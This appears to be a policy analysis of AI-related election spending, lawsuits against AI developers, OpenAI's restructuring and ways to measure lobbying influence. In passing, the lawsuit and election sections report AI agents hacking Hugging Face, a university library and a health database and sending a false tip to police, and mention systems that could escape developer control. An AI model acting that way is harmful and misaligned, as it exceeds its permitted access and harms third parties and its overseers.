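Leading the Future is not independent of the AI industry. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on federal filings, shows that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $75 million of the network's $80.8 million, or 93%. According to Outlook India's *US Midterms 2026*, OpenAI says Brockman gave in a personal capacity and that outside groups do not speak for the company. But the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) notes that OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive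 the group.

Public First is less dependent on the industry, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. Anthropic supplied up to 40% of Public First Action's known funds, on condition that the money not be spent on elections, and most of the other donors are secret. Corporate rivalry explains only part of the conflict. Molly White, who runs the tracker, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that it "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", but Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, was already campaigning against preemption through Americans for Responsible Innovation before Anthropic's first gift.

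Leading the Future names its main donors, but it also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### How much they spent

Published totals differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

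| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future: $37.3 million | Spending for or against named candidates in 50 federal races | Citation Needed |
| Leading the Future: $52.2 million | Everything the lead committee paid out by 14 October, including $47 million in transfers to other committees | Libnanews |
| Leading the Future: at least $54 million | The network's spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
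| Public First: more than $63 million | The network's spending on the midterms, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| All AI super PACs: $79 million | Spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |

Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* warns that adding a transfer to the advertising it later paid for counts the same money twice. The difference between $37.3 million and $54 million probably covers state races, overheads and the policy arm.

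Claims about Leading the Future's income are also too high. The network announced in April that it had raised more than $140 million, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026), and Koltai gives $125 million. If it had received $125 million and spent $54 million, it would have had about $70 million left, but it ended the campaign with just over $20 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The higher figures probably include pledges, and the $80.8 million in filings is more reliable.

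Public First's total of $63 million is harder to check. Leading the Future accounts for $37.3 million of the $79 million, which leaves about $42 million for all other AI super PACs together. At least $21 million of Public First's total therefore seems to have gone to something other than direct spending on congressional candidates. For example, it passed $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

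### What the success rates measure

According to a syndicated report in NDTV Profit after the election, 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed had won (59%), compared with 41 of 48 for Leading the Future (85%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled, and winning both would have raised its rate to 90%.

Leading the Future got the higher win rate largely by choosing candidates who were likely to win anyway. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight each had a 50% chance. The expected number of winners would be 42 (38 plus 4) even if the network had spent nothing.

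Party also mattered more than the skill of any one donor. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculated the share of each large group's general-election spending that helped winners. It was 91% for the main super PAC for House Democrats and 4% for its Republican counterpart. A network that backed more Democrats in competitive seats would have had a better record in November, whatever its advertisements were about.

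Even when spending helps a candidate win, the victory is poor evidence of support for a policy the advertisements never mentioned. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned to talk about subjects such as immigration and the economy, even if that meant leaving AI out. The advertisements for McAdams and Gober took this approach, as did some of Public First's.

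Money is most likely to decide a close primary in which voters barely know the candidates. Public First's best example may be Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. She beat a challenger in March after one of its super PACs spent more than $1.6 million to help her. The money could have made the difference if her victory was narrow, as NDTV Profit calls it, but Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she "sailed" to it.

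### The Bores race

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, more than a fifth of all its spending on federal candidates. Public First spent about $15 million for him, and other groups that favour AI safety rules brought the total spent supporting him to $19 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York City.

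Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the two AI networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, which would make Public First's share nearer $13 million. On either count, far more AI money supported Bores than opposed him. Rogelberg adds that Lasher was already the favourite, so Leading the Future cannot take much credit for the result. It also did not get a congressman who wanted lighter rules, since Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores and told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

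Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes an advocate named Calvin, who noticed that Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate the defeat and thought the group knew it had not caused it. Bores later said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

The attack also cost the network money. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after what NDTV Profit calls massive pushback from OpenAI employees. The gift would have increased the network's funds by nearly a third. Ron Conway, the network's one named Democratic donor, had given only $500,000. He distanced himself from the network in October and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

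The Bores race may not fully explain these decisions. Brockman withdrew in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. By then the public knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a donation to a group that opposes strict AI rules would have looked worse than in the spring. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

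### South Carolina and Florida

Darline Graham, a Republican, took over her brother Lindsey Graham's South Carolina Senate seat in July after his death. President Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024, according to CBS News' *GOP super PAC pays $5 million*. Leading the Future's arms spent $5.2 million to support Darline Graham, according to the tracker's filings. Reports just after the election put the spending at between $4.1 million and $4.8 million.

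Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, attacked her over the money. The campaign's website, Data Center Darline (2026), named Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's founders as the people behind the super PAC and accused them of trying to buy the seat. Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote.

The money may have hurt Graham, but nobody can separate its effect from the national swing to the Democrats. The website also quoted her support for data centres and attacked her for backing tax breaks for them. Andrews could have used both against her even if the super PAC had stayed out of the race. At a minimum, $5.2 million was not enough to protect a candidate on the unpopular side of the issue in a state her party usually wins easily.

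The Leading the Future network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who is now Florida's governor-elect. Donalds then came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. McAdams also called for federal guardrails after his victory. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support, was closer to the network's position, stressing American innovation and competitiveness.

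A donor might still think the money well spent if it leads to meetings with legislators. A few friendly legislators can delay or weaken a bill, which is easier than passing one, so Leading the Future needs less from the winning candidates it backed than Public First does.

### Fear of money and fear of voters

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the technology industry, thinks Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into not regulating AI. Spending $8 million to attack the sponsor of a state law could plausibly do that. It is hard to detect when a legislator quietly drops a bill, so the lack of known cases does not show that the threat failed.

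Other candidates were not deterred. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier safety bill the White House opposed, attacked AI super PACs during his campaign and won a seat in the state Senate. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a Colorado legislator known for his state's AI law, both won seats in Congress with help from Public First. But these candidates chose to run on the issue, so their campaigns are little evidence of how more cautious legislators would react.

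Voters' dislike of data centres probably mattered more than either network's money. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, argued after the election that, on AI, members of Congress would fear voters much more than industry spending. The best evidence comes from local ballot measures, because they carried no party label. Stan counts that data centres lost in 40 of 41 measures, a larger share than in Landes's count.

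Individual candidates' victories are weaker evidence. Miller and colleagues report that Democrats in Texas, Ohio and Wisconsin campaigned on unease about data centres and won. But Democrats were winning across the country, so almost any message they used would look effective. Also, a legislator who fears voters uneasy about data centres can restrict the data centres without regulating AI models.

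The networks changed their approach before November. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Two explanations have been offered, which may both be true. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thinks the companies had underestimated public hostility. TechCrunch, as summarised by UA.News, attributes the change to Leading the Future's view that primaries were a better place to make candidates known and shape their views on AI.

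### Risks for policy organisations

Help from an AI network can be a burden to the candidate who receives it, and the Democratic Party may soon make it a greater one. A rule presented in November would require candidates in the party's 2028 presidential primary to denounce certain outside advertisements, including ones that help them, to take part in official debates. Libnanews reports that the rule covers super PACs and 501(c)(4)s but exempts campaigns purely about policy. A group that wants to influence the primary may therefore do better to advertise about the issue than about a candidate.

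Election spending can also make AI safety look like one party's cause. Jobs and Democracy PAC received $19.4 million from Public First's other committees, while the Republican arm received $8.2 million, according to the filings Koltai cites. The Bores race accounts for much of the gap. But groups sceptical of AI also spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million on attacks against Democrats, according to Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms*. Looking partisan could make it harder to win the Republican votes that a national law still needs.

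Research groups may lose trust because of election spending they did not control. Lasher treated both networks' spending as company money, as does Campaign Legal Center. Nobody seems to have measured whether such views reduce confidence in allied researchers, but it is easy to associate research groups with election networks when the same people run both. Carson leads both Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public First, so a congressional office could reasonably wonder whether a policy paper from the first is connected to the second's plans for the next election. To avoid this suspicion, a research group should have separate leaders and donors from any election network.

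## Using the courts, and answering legal demands from companies

An organisation that cannot afford to compete in elections may still be able to sue a company. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits asked a judge in San Francisco to stop five AI developers from building more capable models. Few groups will bring such an ambitious case. More often, policy organisations help someone with a clearer legal right to act, such as a state attorney general or a company's own employee.

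| Route | Who may use it | What they must show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own lawsuit | An organisation that has suffered a loss the law recognises | A breach of the law, and a link between the breach and the loss | A court order, sometimes money |
| Brief in someone else's case | Almost anyone, usually with the court's permission | That the brief adds something the parties have not said | No order, but some influence on the judges' reasoning |
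| Petition to an attorney general | Anyone | Enough evidence to justify the office's time | An investigation, a settlement or a state lawsuit |
| Complaint to a consumer agency | Anyone | Signs that a company misled consumers or seriously harmed them | An investigation or an order to change; fines mostly for breaking an earlier order or rule |
| Support for a whistleblower | The worker brings the claim, and the group helps | That the worker made a report the law protects and suffered for it | Reinstatement or compensation, and evidence for an enforcer |

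None of these normally counts towards a charity's lobbying limit.

### The suit to freeze frontier development

Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, the children's safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case with other lawyers, including one from the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST).

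The California nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day of filing. The second would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

California's Unfair Competition Law lets a private plaintiff challenge a business practice that is unfair or breaks some other law. A successful plaintiff can have the practice stopped and recover money the defendant took from it, but cannot get damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

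- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Unauthorised access to a computer is already illegal in California, but the state has passed no law against developing superintelligence. The plaintiffs therefore rely partly on public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers the health or property of many people. They also cite a state policy of promoting safe frontier AI, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

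Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and a warning in a filing for Anthropic's share sale that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that the plaintiffs also cite warnings from staff who resigned, including David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI. Courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, and these statements make it hard for the defendants to dismiss the danger as imaginary.

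Some of the quotations are weaker evidence than they seem. The first one the plaintiffs cite is Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an essay by a Hawaii resident who brought his own suit, concedes that Altman was probably joking. Share-sale filings describe worst cases because investors can sue over risks that a company leaves out. An executive who predicts a disaster has not admitted to breaking the law. If courts treat such warnings as confessions, executives may stop giving them, and the public would know less.

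### Standing, causation and the court's power

Before a judge considers any of this, the plaintiffs must show that they have standing, the right to sue. Horvitz & Levy explain that a private plaintiff under this law must have "lost money or property" because of the practice. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

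In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss as grounds to sue, in a case where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. *Justice Evans's first opinion for the court broadens UCL standing* (At the Lectern, 2023) quotes the conditions: the spending must serve a "bona fide, preexisting mission" that the defendant's conduct threatens, and the cost of the lawsuit does not count. Public Citizen can point to decades of consumer work, but a group founded to work on AI risk may find it harder to say what other work it gave up.

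The same case shows how slow this route can be. According to Evans, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*, the doctors sued in July 2012. The court ruled on standing 11 years later, and decided only that the question could go to trial. Still, the plaintiffs were probably wise to choose a state court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create federal standing just by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions.

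Causation is harder to prove against some defendants than others. California does not let a developer escape liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously, but the plaintiffs still have to connect each company's conduct to their own spending. The complaint opens with incidents in which OpenAI's agents tried to hack a university library and got into an Australian health database, and Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to Philadelphia police. None of these incidents involves Google, Meta or SpaceX.

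The defendants will probably also argue that it is not a court's role to halt an industry. OpenAI told the court in the Hawaii case that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. California courts will not apply the Unfair Competition Law to conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. SB 53, the state's frontier safety law, sets conditions on developers without expressly authorising or forbidding what they build, so both sides could cite it.

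Even a sympathetic judge would struggle to define "more capable". METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up varied widely depending on the method. The best system when the suit is filed may also be an unreleased model that the plaintiffs have never seen.

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of danger much stronger than the case for the order the nonprofits are seeking. That seems right. A narrower order, such as a ban on companies testing their models' hacking skills on systems connected to the internet, has a better chance because it would address a harm that has already happened and that existing law prohibits.

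Bot Mutiny reports that by 13 November no defendant had responded to the suit and no judge had ruled. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after being served. Some of the same companies also face a suit with the opposite complaint, alleging that they illegally agreed with one another to slow AI development. A freeze ordered by a judge would not expose them to that accusation.

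### Free speech and briefs in other people's cases

The companies may argue that restricting their models violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected a similar defence from the chatbot company Character.AI, at least at that early stage of the case. Dinçer (2025) explains in *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* that the judge was not persuaded that a chatbot's output expresses anyone's intended message. The defence looks even weaker when the complaint is about hacking.

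Free speech claims are a greater threat to disclosure laws, because these laws compel companies to speak. xAI, now part of SpaceX, is challenging a California law that makes developers summarise their training data. In March 2026, a trial judge found that the law was probably constitutional, partly because the summaries help consumers choose between products, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). xAI appealed the ruling.

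LASST and other groups filed a brief supporting the law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that they want the appeal judges to apply the most lenient test for compelled speech. The trial judge used a middle test, and xAI wants the strictest. If the court adopts the strictest test, the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois could all be at risk, and even the middle test would make them easier to challenge. A group that spent two years getting one of those laws passed therefore has good reason to pay for a brief in a case to which it was never a party.

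A brief ties the group to a litigant it does not control. Encode learned this when it supported Musk.

### The campaign over OpenAI's structure

OpenAI began as a non-profit, which later controlled the business that makes ChatGPT. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control and give the non-profit shares instead. Encode asked to file a brief supporting Musk's request for a court order to stop the change. The judge refused the order the following March. In May 2026 a jury took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to Сега's *Мъск загуби делото срещу OpenAI*. Musk's lawyer said they would appeal.

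The campaigners did better with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and did not have to prove a loss. In April 2025 Encode, LASST and former OpenAI staff helped organise an open letter, under the name Not For Private Gain, that asked both officials to keep OpenAI's non-profit in charge.

In 2024 Public Citizen asked California to investigate OpenAI's non-profit status, and its president suggested that OpenAI could partly fulfil its original promise by paying a charitable foundation. In September 2025 it urged both attorneys general to reject a plan to give the non-profit a $100 billion stake in the business.

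OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the non-profit in control. The attorneys general accepted a revised structure on 28 October.

| What campaigners wanted | Final terms |
|---|---|
| The non-profit keeps control | It appoints and can remove the company's directors, but nearly all of its own directors also sat on the company's board at the start |
| The mission comes before profit | Only on safety and security, where directors may consider nothing else |
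| Limits on investors' returns stay | The limits are gone |
| Someone can stop an unsafe release | A safety committee of the non-profit can |
| The non-profit does not take a large stake in the business (Public Citizen) | It received about 26%, then worth some $130 billion |

The campaign probably made a difference, most plausibly to the first row. OpenAI said it had changed its mind after talking with both attorneys general and hearing from civic leaders. That is unusually direct evidence, though "civic leaders" could include people OpenAI had chosen to consult. Delaware's attorney general had also told the court in December 2024, months before the open letter, that she was reviewing the plan. OpenAI was also under pressure from Musk's lawsuit and from investors who wanted the change finished. Neither attorney general has said who prompted which terms, so the campaigners cannot fairly claim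 all 20 concessions they now track.

### Persuading an enforcer to act

State attorneys general have since become more aggressive. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists claims of consumer deception, public nuisance and breach of a duty of care. In September the state asked for an order letting OpenAI build new models only under independent supervision. Eight more attorneys general sued in their own state courts on 14 October, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that these share human values.

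These officials are asking for part of what the San Francisco plaintiffs want, and they don't face the same problem with standing. A group with good evidence of a danger should therefore usually offer it to an attorney general before suing. The drawback is that the official decides what to do with it. Florida's case is mostly about children and misleading marketing, which fit consumer law much better than the risk of extinction does.

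After Florida's September request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models. It had already announced in August that it was holding back a large training run, so the later statement does not show that the lawsuit caused the pause.

Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer agency, work in a similar way. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington research group, asked the FTC to stop further commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT models. By July the agency was investigating OpenAI, but its questions were largely about data security and false statements about people. It is now examining OpenAI and Anthropic again. A complaint is most likely to succeed if it identifies a specific claim the company made to customers, such as a promise that a product is safe for teenagers, and gives evidence that the company knew it was untrue.

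### Helping whistleblowers

Employees can supply proof of what a company knew, which outside complaints usually lack. Each whistleblower law protects only certain people and certain reports. SB 53, for instance, covers only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents. Someone who tells a journalist or an advocacy group first may lose protection that a report to a regulator would have given.

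A policy organisation can help a worker most by paying for an independent lawyer before the worker discloses anything. The organisation's own lawyer represents the organisation, whose interest in publicity may conflict with the worker's interest in keeping their job. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its staff can also report misleading statements to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, and its rules forbid contracts that obstruct such reports. In 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the commission about the company's confidentiality agreements.

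A group should also keep as little confidential material as it can. Messages between a worker and their lawyer are normally privileged, but messages to a campaigner may not be, and a company can demand them.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI did demand such messages in 2025, while it was fighting Musk's lawsuit. It sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven non-profits that were not parties to the case. They included Encode, the Midas Project, LASST, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation, a charity that had helped lead a separate coalition against the restructuring.

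Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy served him at home during dinner in August with a legal demand from OpenAI. The company wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and it asked Encode for documents about SB 53, then before the legislature. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI asked for a list of everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

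Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in court without fully disclosing its funding, and that this raised a fair question about who was behind it. He said subpoenas were a normal part of litigation and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Calvin denied that Musk was involved in Encode's work and accused OpenAI of using the case to intimidate critics. Johnston said he would have answered a question about Musk's money if OpenAI had simply asked.

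Kwon had some reason to ask about funding, because Musk had given money to the Future of Life Institute years earlier and the institute has reportedly funded Encode. But OpenAI could have learned whether Musk paid for a campaign without reading messages about a state bill, so Kwon's explanation does not justify the whole request. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

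Encode's lawyers objected to handing over private communications, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. The subpoenas still did harm. Johnston said insurers refused to cover the Midas Project because of the dispute, a serious problem for a small watchdog that publishes accusations against wealthy companies. Calvin kept quiet for weeks to avoid distracting from SB 53, and told the story only after Governor Newsom had signed the bill.

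The subpoenas did not silence the best-known targets. A few months later, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and LASST is now helping to sue the company. These examples don't show how smaller groups reacted, and some may have quietly decided not to criticise OpenAI.

### Preparing for a legal fight

A group that receives a federal subpoena should call a lawyer the same day, because it may have only 14 days to object in writing. If the group objects, the company usually has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. The First Amendment can protect a campaign's internal messages. A federal appeals court applied that protection in 2010 to the sponsors of California's ban on same-sex marriage, so the protection does not depend on a group's politics. It is less certain to cover messages to outsiders such as legislators.

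A group can lawfully delete old messages as a matter of routine if it follows a written policy, but it has to stop as soon as it expects litigation. Deleting files after a subpoena arrives puts the group at far greater risk than anything in the files is likely to.

A group that may sue should record staff time as the work happens. For each project, it can note what the company did, how many hours staff spent responding and which planned work they dropped. It should record hours spent preparing the lawsuit separately, because Latham & Watkins' *California Supreme Court Rules on Unfair Competition Law* confirms that they do not count towards standing. The defendants will be able to examine these records. The San Francisco plaintiffs claim that AI companies forced them to divert resources, which lets the defendants ask about their budgets, and probably about their donors.

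Donors should have no say in whom a group sues or when it settles, and the grant agreement should state this. A written board decision, with reasons, is much better evidence of independence than a denial after a subpoena. If a donor owns a competitor of the defendant, as Musk does, the group should expect the defendant to centre its defence on that and may be better off refusing the money.

Insurance is easiest to buy before a dispute starts. A group should ask whether its policy pays for answering a subpoena, since some policies cover only claims against the insured. Small groups could also share a law firm or a defence fund.

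### When a lawsuit helps a bill

A lawsuit can help a legislative campaign by making internal documents public or by showing a gap in existing law. If the San Francisco judge rules that only the legislature can halt AI development, supporters of a ban can cite the ruling to anyone who tells them to use the courts.

Opponents of a bill could also use the same suit against it. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen said the plaintiffs were asking the court to "apply existing law", according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. Opponents could quote him to argue that new rules are unnecessary. Legislators may also prefer to wait for a ruling, which could take years, judging by the doctors' case.

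Lawsuits can also drive away a campaign's allies. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic probably helped the Illinois audit requirement pass, and a company is less likely to endorse a bill whose sponsors are trying to shut down its research. Public Citizen takes no corporate money and has less to lose from suing than a group that negotiates with developers every legislative session. Groups that negotiate over bills should usually leave lawsuits to others and agree with them beforehand on when to file.

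## Judging whether an organisation made a difference

A group that supported a successful bill may have changed the outcome, or the bill might have passed anyway. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) adopts a common definition of influence as a causal relation between what someone prefers and what happens. Under that definition, a group made a difference only if the result would have been worse, in the group's view, without its involvement. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the group, so any claim of influence is partly a guess.

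### Why influence is hard to show

Several groups usually push for the same thing. If either of two groups could have won a clause alone, removing one would have changed nothing, even though the two together mattered. Legislators also hear from staff, constituents, journalists and colleagues. As Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* points out, this makes it very hard to tell whether one piece of information affected a vote.

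Groups also tend to work where they are already likely to succeed. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) examined interest groups, members of Congress and their voters on four issues, using campaign contributions as a stand-in for lobbying contacts. Conservative groups were more likely to lobby members from conservative districts, many of whom would presumably have agreed with them anyway. The estimated effect of lobbying on votes was modest. A funder who rewards wins gives groups another reason to choose goals that are easy to achieve.

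Some successes are invisible because they consist of preventing something. The sponsors of California's SB 53 lost the audit clause, but opponents might have removed much more if nobody had defended the bill. A group may also persuade an official before any proposal is public and then have no reason to lobby, so someone who studied only the later debate would conclude that the group did nothing.

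A failure is just as hard to interpret. A campaign with a one-in-five chance of success will usually fail even if it was well worth funding, so a funder can learn more from ten such grants than from one.

### Four methods

The most direct method is to compare what groups asked for with the final text. In *Die Macht der Informationen*, Klüver (2012) used text-analysis software to do this for 2,696 interest groups and 56 EU initiatives. Success depended much more on how much information a whole coalition gave the EU institutions than on what any one member supplied. *Lobbying in the European Union*, Klüver's book on the same data, adds that the institutions also trade influence for citizens' support and economic power.

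This method measures agreement, which can have other causes. Klüver's sample also comes from public consultations, so it misses any initiative that lobbying stopped earlier. The method also underrates ambitious groups. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bill would have had a maximum penalty of $1 million without outside pressure. One group demands $10 million, another demands $3 million, and the legislature settles on $3 million. The second group gets a perfect score, even if the first group's pressure caused the entire increase.

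A researcher can instead trace a decision step by step, from a group's request to the official's response and the final wording. Dür and Dirk De Bièvre combined a survey with two case studies of EU trade policy, one on agreements with developing countries and one on access to medicines. According to *State-Society Relations in European Trade Policy*, a summary from the Mannheim research centre MZES, campaign groups gained access to policymakers but largely failed to change outcomes. The researchers argue that this is because such groups can do little to help or harm a politician's chances of re-election.

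Two case studies give only weak support for a general rule. Tracing also tends to understate influence, because private conversations leave gaps in the evidence that a strict researcher may treat as proof that nothing happened. This could explain some of the campaigners' apparent failure. Researchers also disagree about how much influence counts as a lot. Dür mentions a study that judged an oil companies' forum not particularly influential, although the forum had opposed an EU compensation fund for oil spills and the fund was never set up.

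Asking insiders can reveal influence that documents miss. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. In 15 of them, the experts said that industry influenced US policy through agenda-setting, which means affecting which problems and solutions officials consider. But interviews record what people believe, and ten of the 17 were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups or foundations. The researchers approached nobody who was working for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Each side may also see the other as stronger. Dür reports that campaigners and business lobbyists complain of each other's power over EU trade policy.

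The remaining method is to compare similar cases. Logeart (2025) matched organisations that had met EU policymakers with comparable ones that had not. Those with access were more likely to get what they wanted, especially if they met officials more often or met higher-ranking ones. Logeart then looked at what happened when officials changed, and concluded that the effect came mostly from political connections rather than from the information groups supplied. However, matching can only account for differences the researcher has measured, and groups that get meetings may also be better run in ways the data don't include.

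Experiments deal with that problem by randomly selecting whom a lobbyist approaches. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2024) reports four field experiments with three lobbyists in two US state legislatures, which found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' policy positions. Three lobbyists is a very small sample, and the experiments used public measures of legislators' positions, so they could not detect a clause that a staff member quietly rewrote. Evidence on whole bills is even scarcer. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, note that few legislatures systematically publish which groups lobbied on each bill.

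Klüver compared coalitions and Logeart compared individual organisations, so they answered different questions, even though they seem to disagree about whether information or connections matter more. It is possible that coalitions win because of the information they provide, while individual members gain access to policymakers through their connections.

Dür recommends combining methods, because tracing tends to understate influence and comparing texts tends to overstate it. A claim of influence that both methods support is fairly safe.

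### From evidence to a probability

Evidence should change a belief about influence only as far as it fits one explanation better than the others. For example, a funder might think there is a 30% chance that a legislature would not have adopted a clause without a particular group. The funder might then find a dated draft showing that the group proposed the clause before anyone else is known to have asked for it, in unusual wording that later appeared in the law.

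Suppose such a draft would turn up in 60% of cases where the group was the cause and 15% of cases where it was not, which makes a draft four times as likely when the group was the cause. Out of 1,000 cases like this one, the group would be the cause in 300, and a draft would turn up in 180 of those. A draft would also turn up in 105 of the other 700. The group would therefore be the cause in 180 of the 285 cases with a draft, or 63%.

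The draft is not conclusive, because the bill's author may already have planned the clause and asked the group to write it. Other kinds of evidence are stronger or weaker. The figures below are also invented, and each row starts again from 30%.

| What the funder finds | Chance of finding it if the group was the cause | Chance if it was not | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early draft with unusual wording that reached the law | 60% | 15% | 63% |
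| An official with no reason to flatter the group gives it the credit | 50% | 20% | 52% |
| The group announces that it won | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| No early draft, in files that ought to contain one | 40% | 85% | 17% |

The group's own announcement is little evidence of its influence, because most groups would make one whether or not they had made a difference. The last row applies only if the funder can see the files. If the negotiations were closed, a missing draft is much weaker evidence that the group had no influence.

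The starting belief matters as much as the evidence. A funder who began at 10% would reach only 31% after finding the same draft, so it helps to record the starting figure, and the reasons for it, before looking. Two pieces of evidence also count separately only if they have separate origins, so two senators who heard the story from the same lobbyist are closer to one witness than two.

### Three outcomes compared

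The table applies these methods to three outcomes that policy organisations wanted: the audit clause in Illinois, the defeat of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and Anthropic's decision to give evaluators employee-level access. "Moderate" means that a group did something that plausibly affected the decision, but another cause could explain the result. "Weak" means there is little evidence beyond timing or shared aims. None of the three qualifies as "strong", which would require dated records of a group's effect and no other likely cause.

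| | Illinois audit clause | Defeat of the moratorium | Evaluators inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company interests | Strong rival: OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill with the audit in it | Unlikely: trade associations generally want to override state laws | Strong rival: Anthropic was about to list its shares and had reason to look trustworthy |
| Incidents | Unlikely: both houses voted before the July break-in | No known role | Strong rival: Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three organisations |
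| Staff pressure | No known role | No known role | Plausible: a former researcher's public resignation came in September, as did the promise of access |
| Voters | Little sign | Plausible: parents and artists objected | Indirect, through the threat of stricter laws |
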